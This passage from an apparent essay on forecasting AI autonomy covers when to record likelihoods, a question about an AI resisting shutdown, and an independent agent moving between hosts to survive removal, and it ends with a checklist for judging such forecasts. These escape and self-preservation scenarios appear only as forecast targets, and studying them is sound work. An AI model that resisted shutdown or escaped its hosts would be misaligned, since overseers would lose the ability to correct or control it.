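The forecasters should write down the likelihoods before the deadline. Otherwise, after a hit, a sceptic could say that 90 days was always going to be easy and that lasting a year is the hard part. A forecaster who had thought the milestone 40% likely even without a later independent agent would raise their forecast only from 10% to 14% after a hit. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed a similar problem with a question about an AI resisting shutdown. People who doubt that AI is dangerous may expect the question to resolve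 as yes on a technicality, so a yes would hardly change their view.

The likelihoods for 2035 must depend on the 2030 result, since an agent that had already moved between hosts would be more likely to survive an attempt to remove it. They should also reflect that governments might respond to the earlier success with stricter controls.

### A checklist for readers

- *Event.* Does the forecast specify what kind of independence it means, and who will decide whether it has happened?
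- *Date.* Is there a calendar deadline, with a probability for at least one earlier date?
- *Assumed policy.* Does the forecast assume that present laws continue, or does it include a guess about what governments will do?
- *Method.* Does the number come from a survey, a base rate, a trend or a chain of conditions, and which input affects it most?
- *Range.* Which other probabilities does the forecaster consider reasonable, and which assumptions lead to them?
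- *What would change it.* Can the forecaster name an event before 2030 that would raise the number and one that would lower it, and say by how much? Without these, readers may have little to check until 2041.
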